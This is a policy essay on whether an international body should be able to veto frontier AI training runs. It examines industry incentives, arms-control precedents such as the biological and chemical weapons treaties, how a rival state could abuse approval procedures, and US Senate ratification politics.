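OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached nearly $70 billion by late September, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). The Business Times had reported a little over $40 billion six weeks earlier, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single source cited in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). These figures scale up a recent period's sales to a full year, and neither company is likely to have earned that much in any twelve months so far.

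Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic, after two consecutive profitable quarters, was preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Fortune reported in July that Amazon had since raised its plan. The total overstates these companies' spending on AI because it includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but it leaves out many other companies.

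Most of a developer's computing equipment would keep some value if an international body refused a training run. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each and expects them to last five years. The chips would lose about $50 million in value a month, so leaving them idle during a three-month review would waste about $150 million. But the developer could use them to run its existing models, or rent them out. It would probably lose more from delayed sales of its next model, and investors who had counted on those sales would lose money too.

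Governments share this exposure. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only 4 per cent of the economy. He cautioned that other sectors would probably have grown faster without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. The government has yet to collect most of the tax revenue it hopes the boom will bring. Since July 2025 American law has let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which lowers their tax bills while they build. So the government has a reason to want the boom to last until it can tax the profits.

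### Washington, Beijing and Paris

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and federal agencies can offer foreign buyers loans and guarantees. At a summit in June 2026, Helberg, the State Department official, urged governments to treat AI as a source of growth, and his colleague Landau said that "governments didn't build the frontier of technology here. Our companies did", IANS reported.

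A veto would make such exports less dependable, since customers could not be sure the international body would allow the next model. But American companies would not necessarily lose customers to Chinese suppliers if the body treated both the same way. The administration itself damaged confidence in American supply when it cut allied customers off from Anthropic's models in June.

China supports its developers more directly. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes direct funding and preferential access to computing power. A state-backed AI fund opened in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and some local governments give companies vouchers for computing time. But Beijing is also willing to hold back its national champions when it makes the decision itself. In 2020, officials halted the financial firm Ant Group's stock market listing two days before it was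 due, and since 2023 companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment.

In Europe, the French developer Mistral has had the clearest influence on regulation. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models that other products are built on, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied against the rules with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it. The final law still set binding rules for these models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. Frazier wrote that French officials devoted substantial resources to promoting Mistral at the Paris summit of February 2025. At the same summit, President Macron promised investors that he would "simplify" EU rules.

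Mistral is far smaller than its American rivals. In September 2025 investors valued it at €11.7 billion, after the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion. France might therefore gain commercially from a veto that delayed OpenAI but not Mistral. France would gain less if Mistral reached the review threshold just as it began to catch up.

### Where the lobbying money goes

AI companies and their investors spend heavily on American politics, but they don't all agree on regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to oppose candidates who favour strict state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models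 and promised it substantial financial backing.

This money mostly concerns who may regulate AI within the United States. It shows that companies care about regulation, but it is poor evidence that they made the government reject an international veto. No draft treaty has yet put such a veto before Congress. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column, claims that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI stopped a proposed industry self-regulator in August by calling Trump. They reportedly objected that it would entrench the three leading developers. The column gave no source for this account. If the account is true, these companies blocked even a domestic body, but they did so to keep their competitors from benefiting.

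### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The closest precedent for commercial resistance to international inspectors is the attempt to add inspections to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspectorate, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to create one. In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete text of about 200 pages.

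Each member would have declared its biodefence work, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and some other sites that handled dangerous microbes. A few inspectors could have visited randomly chosen declared sites for up to two days, with two weeks' notice. They would have seen buildings and equipment and talked to staff, but they could not have taken samples, and the host government would have decided how much access to give. A state could also have demanded a more intrusive investigation of a suspected weapons site, but this would have needed a majority vote of the new organisation's executive council.

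The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents large drug companies, had opposed random visits since the mid-1990s. It was more willing to accept investigations of specific accusations if there were strong protections against frivolous ones. A drug company may have spent years improving the microbe that makes its product, and a thief who took a few living cells could grow more. Even without samples, a visitor might learn from the equipment, growth medium or temperature settings how the company achieved its yields. Companies also feared that the public would associate them with germ warfare just because inspectors had visited. In 1994 Russian officials had visited Pfizer sites in the United States under a separate arrangement, which reportedly hardened the industry's opposition.

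On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected Tóth's text and said amendments could not fix it. He argued that it would not catch cheats, since a state could make biological weapons in a small, undeclared laboratory. He also said it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" and might weaken export controls. The talks collapsed, and that December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

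The reference to national security became clearer six weeks after Mahley's speech, when Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in The New York Times that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and planned to reproduce a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had made. Officials told the reporters that the need to keep this work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol, and a rival might well have called some of it a violation of the convention.

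The drug companies and the biodefence agencies wanted the same result, so the American decision alone cannot show which mattered more. Other governments' choices provide some evidence. Britain, Germany and Switzerland also had large drug industries, and European trade groups shared many of PhRMA's worries, but all three governments were willing to finish the negotiations based on Tóth's text. British officials had run practice inspections and concluded that inspected sites could protect their trade secrets. None of the three countries had a biodefence programme as large as America's. This suggests that commercial objections alone would not have led the US to reject the text, though they gave the government an argument it could make in public.

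AI developers are in a similar position to the drug companies. A stolen copy of a model's weights, like a stolen living cell, can give a thief the finished product without the years of research behind it. A veto would also require developers to disclose far more than Tóth's protocol, under which inspectors would have visited for two days and could not have closed a plant.

### Why chemical companies supported inspection

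The American chemical industry, by contrast, had supported the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the country's industrial chemicals, advised negotiators for more than a decade and lobbied the Senate, which approved the treaty with conditions in 1997. Some of the association's members now receive international inspectors at a few days' notice. PhRMA also supported the treaty, so its later opposition did not come from a general dislike of international inspectors.

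Starting three years after it took effect, the Chemical Weapons Convention barred members from trading certain chemicals with non-members. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the United States stayed out of Tóth's proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention.

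Chemical companies also had fewer secrets to protect than drug makers and more reason to accept inspections. They make many of their products in bulk by well-known processes, and an inspector can check for a forbidden chemical without learning the whole recipe. Iraq had bought ingredients for poison gas from Western suppliers, and companies wanted to show that they were not involved in that trade. Drug makers, by contrast, worried that inspections would create suspicion where there had been none.

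The chemical industry had also helped to write the rules. American companies hosted trial inspections during the talks, and the treaty has a separate annex on protecting confidential information. Because the United States had already begun to destroy its chemical weapons, the companies and the armed forces did not unite against inspectors the way they did in 2001.

AI companies might likewise accept inspectors if they would lose customers by staying out. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a forum in July 2026 that could have this effect. It would set standards and supply AI to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". But the United States would lead it, and a Chinese developer that could sell its own models would lose less by staying out than an American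 chemical exporter would have lost if the United States had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### What the AI companies have endorsed

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei urged the Security Council to cooperate on AI at the same meeting where Kratsios rejected a global regulator. This disagreement suggests that the leading developers do not dictate American policy. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and The New Indian Express observed that a company does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing it.

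However, neither executive asked the Council for an international veto over frontier AI development. Altman wanted international standards, "accurate and speedy" reports of incidents and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. He also wanted common tests for dangerous models, notification of serious incidents, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments.

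In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that the most capable projects would eventually need an international authority able to inspect them and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment". Altman also asked the Senate that May for an American agency to license powerful models. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In February 2026 he again proposed a body like the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

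Amodei (2026) set out the most detailed position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company and check its safety practices. Developers in democracies would then agree on standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where there were legal obstacles. The last step was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, this might extend to a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors, but he thought a full global pause unlikely because it would be hard to verify. He also wanted the United States to widen its lead over China during the next three to five years to create room for negotiating limits later.

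| Proposal | Who could stop a training run |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023: an international authority for the most capable projects | Possibly the authority, though the post mentions only limits on deployment and security |
| Altman, February 2026: a body like the IAEA | Unclear, and the IAEA itself does not license reactors |
| Altman, July 2026: a US-led forum for standards | The developer or its government, though the forum might withhold technology |
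| Altman and Amodei, 23 September 2026: standards, tests and incident reports | The developer or its government |
| Amodei, September 2026: evaluators, then agreed limits on the pace of progress | The developer or its government, under limits they had accepted |
| Amodei, November 2026: an American law on frontier AI | The American government, if Congress gave it that power |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed an American law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. He still wanted Washington to try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objected that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.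 The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thought an international deal was probably necessary and criticised Amodei for saying little about one.

Many of the companies' employees want their government to prepare for such a deal. They signed this year's letter about tools for slowing frontier AI, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. But the letter left governments to decide whether to slow down.

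Anthropic has offered outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and much the same access as its own risk assessors, The Indian Express reported. The company evidently believes that outsiders it trusts can see sensitive work without leaking secrets. Drug companies similarly admit American regulators, who cannot legally disclose trade secrets, but did not want foreign inspectors. Amodei cites bank examiners as a precedent, but The New Indian Express pointed out that they work for the banking supervisor, whereas an AI developer would invite its own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact what they publish. An international body would choose its own staff, some of whom might be Chinese.

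### Who gains from restraint

Some critics think the leading companies want rules to protect their lead. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar charge, saying Amodei's September plan would hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

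Safety standards could plausibly favour large companies over start-ups. If meeting a standard cost $50 million, a company with sales of $65 billion a year would spend less than a thousandth of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half its money. Limits that developers agree among themselves could also work like a cartel, which is why Amodei's second step may need an exemption from competition law. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning share sales when they addressed the Security Council, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Sound The Alarm On AI Risks At UN*. A reputation for caution might reassure investors.

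Their conduct only partly supports the suspicion. ABC News noted that both companies released new models within days of calling for a slower pace. Elon Musk, who endorsed the call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Yet Anthropic gave up military business rather than let the Pentagon decide how to use its models. Karpf, one of Amodei's critics, was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine but still did not want the industry to police itself.

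An international veto would suit the leading companies much less than common standards would. They are usually the first to attempt a larger training run, so they would be the first the body could stop, and their competitors could catch up while they waited. A company might therefore oppose a veto for commercial reasons even if it wanted AI to advance more slowly.

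## How a rival could misuse the approval process

A company waiting for an international licence would worry that its competitors might catch up, and its government would worry about the states on the licensing agency's board that wanted this to happen. Suppose a company in country A applies on 1 March for permission to begin a frontier training run. The board has 15 member states, including A and its rival B, and B wants the run to start as late as possible.

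Under Belfield's plan for national regulators, a company's safety argument would include evidence of the capabilities and risks the company expected, details of its security, and plans for testing the model. Outside assessors could comment on the argument. Belfield thought this would add little to a company's work, because developers already assess risks before such an expensive project. That is plausible when only the company's own government reads the argument, but under an international body B would read it too.

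B could present every move as caution and never have to admit its motive. Some of its objections might even be right. Other members might suspect obstruction but could rarely prove it.

### Writing the rules and choosing the reviewers

The agency would first have to define which projects need approval, probably by the amount of computation used in training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, warned that such rules may quickly go out of date, because a system's capabilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. The agency would have to keep revising its definition, and B could argue for whichever version favored its own developers. If A's companies relied on huge training runs while B's got similar results by letting a smaller model compute for longer before answering, B would want the definition to count only the computation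 used in training.

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, doubted that a single licensing body could handle all the risks of a general-purpose technology. He also expected the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on such a body. A broad mandate would help a rival state, which could object to a training run over the risk of cyberattacks and then, once the company had answered, over the risk of unemployment.

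Vague standards would help B even more. After the American government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. He predicted that the government would refuse every request until it had a standard. He was too pessimistic, since the government lifted the restrictions within weeks. But it did so through informal negotiations, as *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out. On an international board, B could use such negotiations to trade its vote for something unrelated, such as easier access to A's chips.

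Officials may also favour their own country without meaning to obstruct anyone. According to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, the American government made clear during the June episode that Americans' access to AI came before foreigners'. Officials from A and B would bring similar loyalties to an international board.

The agency would also need reviewers and a director. The NPT could use the IAEA, which was already more than a decade old, but *Article III* of the draft treaty to prevent superintelligence in If Anyone Builds It would have to create a new agency. If members had to agree unanimously on appointments, B could block so many reviewers that the agency couldn't do its work.

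The United States has done something similar at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, has seats for seven judges and needs three to hear a case. Members appoint the judges by consensus. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and began blocking all appointments in 2017. By mid-December 2019 only one judge remained.

American officials said the judges had exceeded their authority. They complained that the judges missed the 90-day deadline for rulings, treated earlier rulings as precedent, and created obligations that members had never negotiated, especially limits on duties against unfairly cheap imports. The European Union and others agreed that some of these complaints needed an answer. In 2019 a New Zealand diplomat drafted principles to address them, but Washington replied that new language would not help until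 someone explained why the judges had ignored the existing rules. About 130 members have since backed a proposal to fill the empty seats, arguing that one government should not deprive everyone else of a working appeals system. The American complaint may well be sincere, but a government that only wanted to avoid losing cases could block appointments in the same way.

A powerful member can also try to remove the person in charge. In 2000 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, unanimously reappointed its director-general, José Bustani. In April 2002 they dismissed him at the request of the United States, the largest contributor to the agency's budget.

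The American government accused Bustani of financial mismanagement, demoralising his staff and "ill-considered initiatives". Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent his inspectors there and weakened the case for war. John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign against him, still said years later that the problem was incompetence. In 2003 an administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded Bustani compensation, but he did not get his job back. The tribunal held that letting members remove the head of an agency at their discretion would endanger the independence of international officials. Both accounts could be partly true, but a future director of an AI agency would know that offending a great power might end their career.

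### Six months of questions

Once the review began, B could ask for more evidence. Belfield lists demands that a regulator might reasonably make before a model's release, such as further tests, stronger safeguards or additional training on different data. Similar demands before training could take weeks to meet, and B could follow each answer with another question.

Suppose B's questions stretch the review to six months, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months. If B's developers were level with A's company on 1 March and kept working, their systems could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)) by the time A's company could begin.

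The table gives the rival's advantage for other rates and for a shorter review. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives doubling times of five months for AI's cybersecurity capabilities and seven months for software development.

| Doubling time | Advantage after a three-month review | Advantage after a six-month review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
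| 5 months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

These figures assume steady progress by B and none by A's company during the review. But the company could continue its research and improve its existing models. If that gave it half its normal progress, a six-month review would set it back three months. A country that started seven months ahead, as Finke estimated for the United States, would still be a month ahead after losing six months.

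The calculation also assumes that B's progress does not depend on A's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If so, B would gain less from delaying A than the table suggests, though it could still narrow the gap.

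The threat of retaliation might restrain B once its own companies need licences, because A could question their applications just as slowly. But a country that is behind reaches the threshold for approval later, and until then A has no applications from it to delay. Fist and colleagues want any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers and countries, and a long review that only some competitors have to undergo would not meet that condition.

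### What B learns from the file

Even if A's company eventually got its licence, B would have seen the application, and what it learned could make theft easier. Belfield reported in 2024 that no developer met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A full account of a company's defences would therefore show a thief where they were weak. B could also pass the training plans to its own developers, or give a newspaper the most alarming page of the risk assessment to turn the public against the project.

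Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, urged caution about talks between the United States and China in November 2026. "Be very aware of what information you are able to expect in return", she said, according to Broadband Breakfast. Two rival states would both have to submit files for approval, but the state whose developers were ahead would reveal more.

The leak might come from someone other than B. American intelligence reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to help plotters against Saddam Hussein, and Iran made a comparable accusation against the IAEA in 2025. On 12 June that year, the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The vote followed a report by the director-general, Rafael Grossi, on undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote.

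Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi of issuing a biased report that helped Israel find a pretext for war. Iranian media also said that captured Israeli documents showed the Agency giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists, but this remains unproven. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency. Grossi replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, and that nobody could treat his report as grounds for military action. He also complained about secrecy, because the Agency had concluded that Iran had obtained confidential Agency documents.

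During the bombing of Iran, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that nobody really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions. The United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is harder to inspect. His description mostly fits Iran too, which did not deny enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and directed much of its anger at the timing, motives and consequences of the IAEA's report. An AI licensing body would have fewer agreed facts to rely on, because its most important finding would be a forecast about a model that did not yet exist.

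### Voting and appeal

When the questions ended, the board would vote. If approval needed 10 of the 15 votes, B and five partners could block the run, since only nine members would remain to support it. If the agency instead let a run go ahead unless 10 members objected, six members could protect a run by not objecting, even if the other nine thought it dangerous.

If a decision needs q votes from a board of n members, n − q + 1 members can prevent it by withholding their votes. This stops the run if runs need the board's approval, but lets it proceed if runs are allowed unless the board votes to stop them. If a small state abstained because it depended on both A, which wants the run, and B, which opposes it, it would help B under the first rule and A under the second.

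Some organisations ignore abstentions when they count votes, which can change the result. In March 2002 the American motion against Bustani won 17 votes in the OPCW's 41-member executive council, where it needed 28, two-thirds of all members. A month later the United States took the matter to the conference of all members, which required only two-thirds of those voting. Forty-eight states voted to dismiss him, seven voted against and 43 abstained, so fewer than half of the states that took part supported his removal. By contrast, the commission that dealt with disputes under START worked by consensus, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), so no member could outvote another.

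If B lost the vote, it could appeal. If the run had to wait for the result, B would gain months even from a hopeless appeal. A WTO member that loses a case can now appeal to an Appellate Body with no judges, and the ruling does not take effect while the appeal is pending. But if training could continue during appeals, A's company could appeal against a refusal and finish the run before anyone ruled on it.

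### Making obstruction harder

Changing the voting rules would help only partly. Suppose A and B had four votes each, the other 13 members had one each, and approval needed two-thirds of the 21 votes, or 14. B could then block a run with four partners, instead of the five it needed when votes were equal. At the International Monetary Fund, where voting power roughly follows economic size, the United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 85 per cent.

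Requiring only a simple majority would make it harder for B to obstruct a run, since B would need seven partners, but it would also let A get a dangerous run approved with only seven partners. Barring A and B from voting on each other's applications would not help unless the agency also lowered the number of votes required for approval. If that number stayed at 10, any four of the remaining 13 members could block a run.

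The agency could let experts decide instead of governments, but B would then try to influence who was appointed. Choosing reviewers by lot from a long list would stop B from selecting them for a particular case, although governments would still fight over who was on the list. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier developers and national governments. B would struggle to influence ordinary people chosen by lot, unless they were its own citizens and feared punishment at home. Governments that already object to foreign officials might object even more to foreign citizens who answered to no government.

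Brundage hopes AI systems could become credible auditors. They might read a long application in hours, leaving B less time for delay. But the most capable AI auditors would probably be trained by the companies under review or their competitors, so B could reasonably question their impartiality.

Deadlines with automatic approval would be more effective against delay. In the United States, a company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the regulator objects. European drug regulators have 210 days to assess a medicine, but this excludes the time the company spends answering questions. If an AI agency copied the European rule, B could prolong the review by continuing to ask questions. The agency could instead allow itself 90 days and one pause of up to 30 days. The wait would then be at most four months, which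 in the earlier example would put A's company behind by no more than a factor of two.

Automatic approval is a safety risk, however, because a dangerous run would go ahead without a decision if the agency had too few staff or could not agree. A's company could also deliberately submit more documents than the reviewers could read before the deadline. The Food and Drug Administration can rely on its own staff and can halt a trial that has already begun. An international agency would need a similar power to intervene during training.

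To prevent leaks, reviewers could read the evidence in a secure facility and send the board only their conclusion. WTO panels restricted access to companies' most sensitive information in the dispute over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing. But without seeing the evidence, the board would have little basis for overruling the reviewers, and B could claim that they had hidden something. The agency would therefore have to win as much trust in its reviewers as if they made the decision themselves.

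Narrowing the grounds for refusal would give B less to argue about. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, warns that a government with wide discretion to shut down models will probably use it arbitrarily. Cato wants a clear threshold and a hearing before a judge. Anthropic's draft American bill is similar, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

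An international version would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to stop a training run, so the rival could no longer block one just by asking questions. It would also be weaker than prior approval, since the company could begin unless the agency won its case. Proving a foreseeable risk before training would be especially difficult. The agency would also need an independent court, and its members might fail to agree on judges, as WTO members have.

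States could avoid individual applications by imposing the same restriction on everyone. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers make only inference chips, an idea close to Scher and Thiergart's. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, this would stop frontier training for perhaps ten years. B would then have no application from A to delay. However, one of the researchers said the chips could be set up to run only approved models, which would bring back the disputes over approving finished models.

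### Vetoes for the great powers

A and B could each demand a veto inside the agency, like the one the Soviet Union insisted on keeping in the Security Council because it expected to lose most votes. The effect of such a veto would depend on the default rule.

| Default rule | Board decides by 10 votes of 15 | A and B also have vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| A run is forbidden until the board approves it | Any six members can stop a run | A or B alone can stop any run |
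| A run is allowed until the board forbids it | Any six members can protect a run | A or B alone can protect any run |

If runs were forbidden by default, B could use its veto to stop all of A's runs without support from any other member, and A could do the same to B. Neither would be likely to sign unless it was content for both to stop. If runs were allowed by default, each could veto the other's attempts to restrict its developers. Both might then sign, but the agency could restrict only the other 13 members.

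The agency can't know in advance whether an objection will be malicious, so a rule that always let A ignore a dishonest refusal would also let it ignore an honest one. Independent reviewers and deadlines could make misuse less likely, but A would still have to accept some risk of unfair treatment in return for a chance to stop B's most dangerous projects. Whether this is worthwhile for A depends on how much more it fears an accident in B's laboratories than a delay in its own.

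A great power might keep a practical veto even under a treaty that gave it none. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that an international network of AI safety institutes should have authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. But according to *new ai safety treaty paper out*, a post about the proposal, states would be ultimately responsible for enforcing the treaty, including any pause. So A's government would have to stop its own company. It might do so to keep B in the treaty, but would be less willing if it believed B had manipulated the decision.

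States have often accepted agreements that give an outside body no role. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, which they called a political choice. The figure gives minor and major agreements equal weight, so it cannot show what the great powers would accept for AI, but it does suggest that governments that want a limit do not always want an outside body to oversee it.

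In November 2026 the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If states set these constraints in advance, such as a cap on computation or a list of required tests, an auditor would only have to check whether a developer had met them. B could no longer vote on A's individual runs or ask endless questions about them. It could still try to influence how the constraints were written and who the auditors were, and A could still ignore an unfavourable audit.

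Auditing would help much less if the board had to approve each run, because B would still have its vote. The approach Martin and Kelly describe is therefore more promising as a substitute for an international veto than as a way to prevent its misuse.

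## Senate ratification and American opposition to binding treaties

Even if negotiators designed an AI agency that a rival could not easily misuse, an American president would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate to join it by treaty. The Senate has sometimes approved intrusive arms control, but on its own conditions. An AI treaty approved on the terms the Senate set for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 would leave the agency with little veto power.

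### From signature to ratification

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to agree to a treaty, so if all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. According to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*, small states at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 wanted the Senate to control treaties because each state had an equal say there. Today the 34 senators from the 17 least populous states represent about 7 per cent of Americans and could block a treaty, though they come from both parties and rarely vote together.

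The president signs a treaty first and then decides whether to submit it to the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but never submitted it. The year before, senators had voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that bound the United States without also limiting emissions from developing countries, which then included China.

A submitted treaty goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, which can hold it for years. If it reaches the floor, senators vote on a resolution of ratification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), this resolution allows the president to ratify the treaty, which the Senate does not do itself. Arthur Rynearson, a former Senate lawyer, reasoned in an oral history that because senators may withhold consent for any reason, they may also attach conditions to it.

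The United States can leave a treaty much more easily than it can join one. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. When members of Congress sued over President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without settling who has the power to end a treaty. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without congressional approval, but no president has tested it. The next president might therefore be able to withdraw alone from an AI treaty that had needed the votes of as many as 67 senators, and China would have reason to wonder how long the United States would stay in it.

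### Five treaties

In the 60 years before 2015, the United States signed around 20 arms control agreements that affected its own weapons or military activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*. The Senate voted down only one. Three others, which the Senate would probably have rejected, never came to a vote, and the government renegotiated one of these. This record is better than the Senate's reputation suggests, but it leaves out agreements that presidents never attempted because they expected to lose.

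The table shows how five treaties fared, including two that had nothing to do with weapons.

| Treaty | Vote | Votes needed | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, April 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 29 |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban, October 1999 | 48–51 | 67 | 4 |
| New START, December 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 13 |
| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, December 2012 | 61–38 | 66 | 8 |
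| Law of the Sea convention | No floor vote | – | – |

The Chemical Weapons Convention had support from people whom Republicans trusted. President George H. W. Bush's administration had negotiated and signed it. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that he and the other chiefs wanted early ratification, in a statement that a supporter read into the Congressional Record. The chemical industry also supported the treaty. But Clinton's administration asked the Senate to postpone a vote in 1996 because it expected to lose. In 1997 all 45 Democrats voted in favour, while Republicans split, with 29 in favour and 26 against, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*.

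Opponents of the test ban argued that American warheads might become unreliable without tests and that other countries could hide small explosions. Timing also hurt the treaty. Republican leaders scheduled the vote with about two weeks' notice, and a few Republicans refused to agree to a delay that 62 senators had requested in a letter. Four Republicans voted for the treaty, and one Democrat, Robert Byrd, voted "present" (The Japan Times, *The shortsighted U.S. Senate*, 1999). According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, the Senate had not defeated a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles, nearly 80 years earlier.

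The Senate approved New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and restored inspections, after President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and plants that maintain American warheads. Opponents worried that a sentence in the treaty's preamble would restrict missile defences, so the Senate issued a statement that it would not.

The disabilities convention would have required little of the United States, whose own disability law had been a model for it. The committee of experts that oversees the convention can only make recommendations, but opponents warned that it might interfere with parents who homeschooled their children. Thirty-six Republican senators had also said they would not consider any treaty in the weeks between an election and the new Congress. If a committee with no enforcement power could draw that much opposition to a treaty,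 an AI board able to halt an American company's largest project would presumably draw more.

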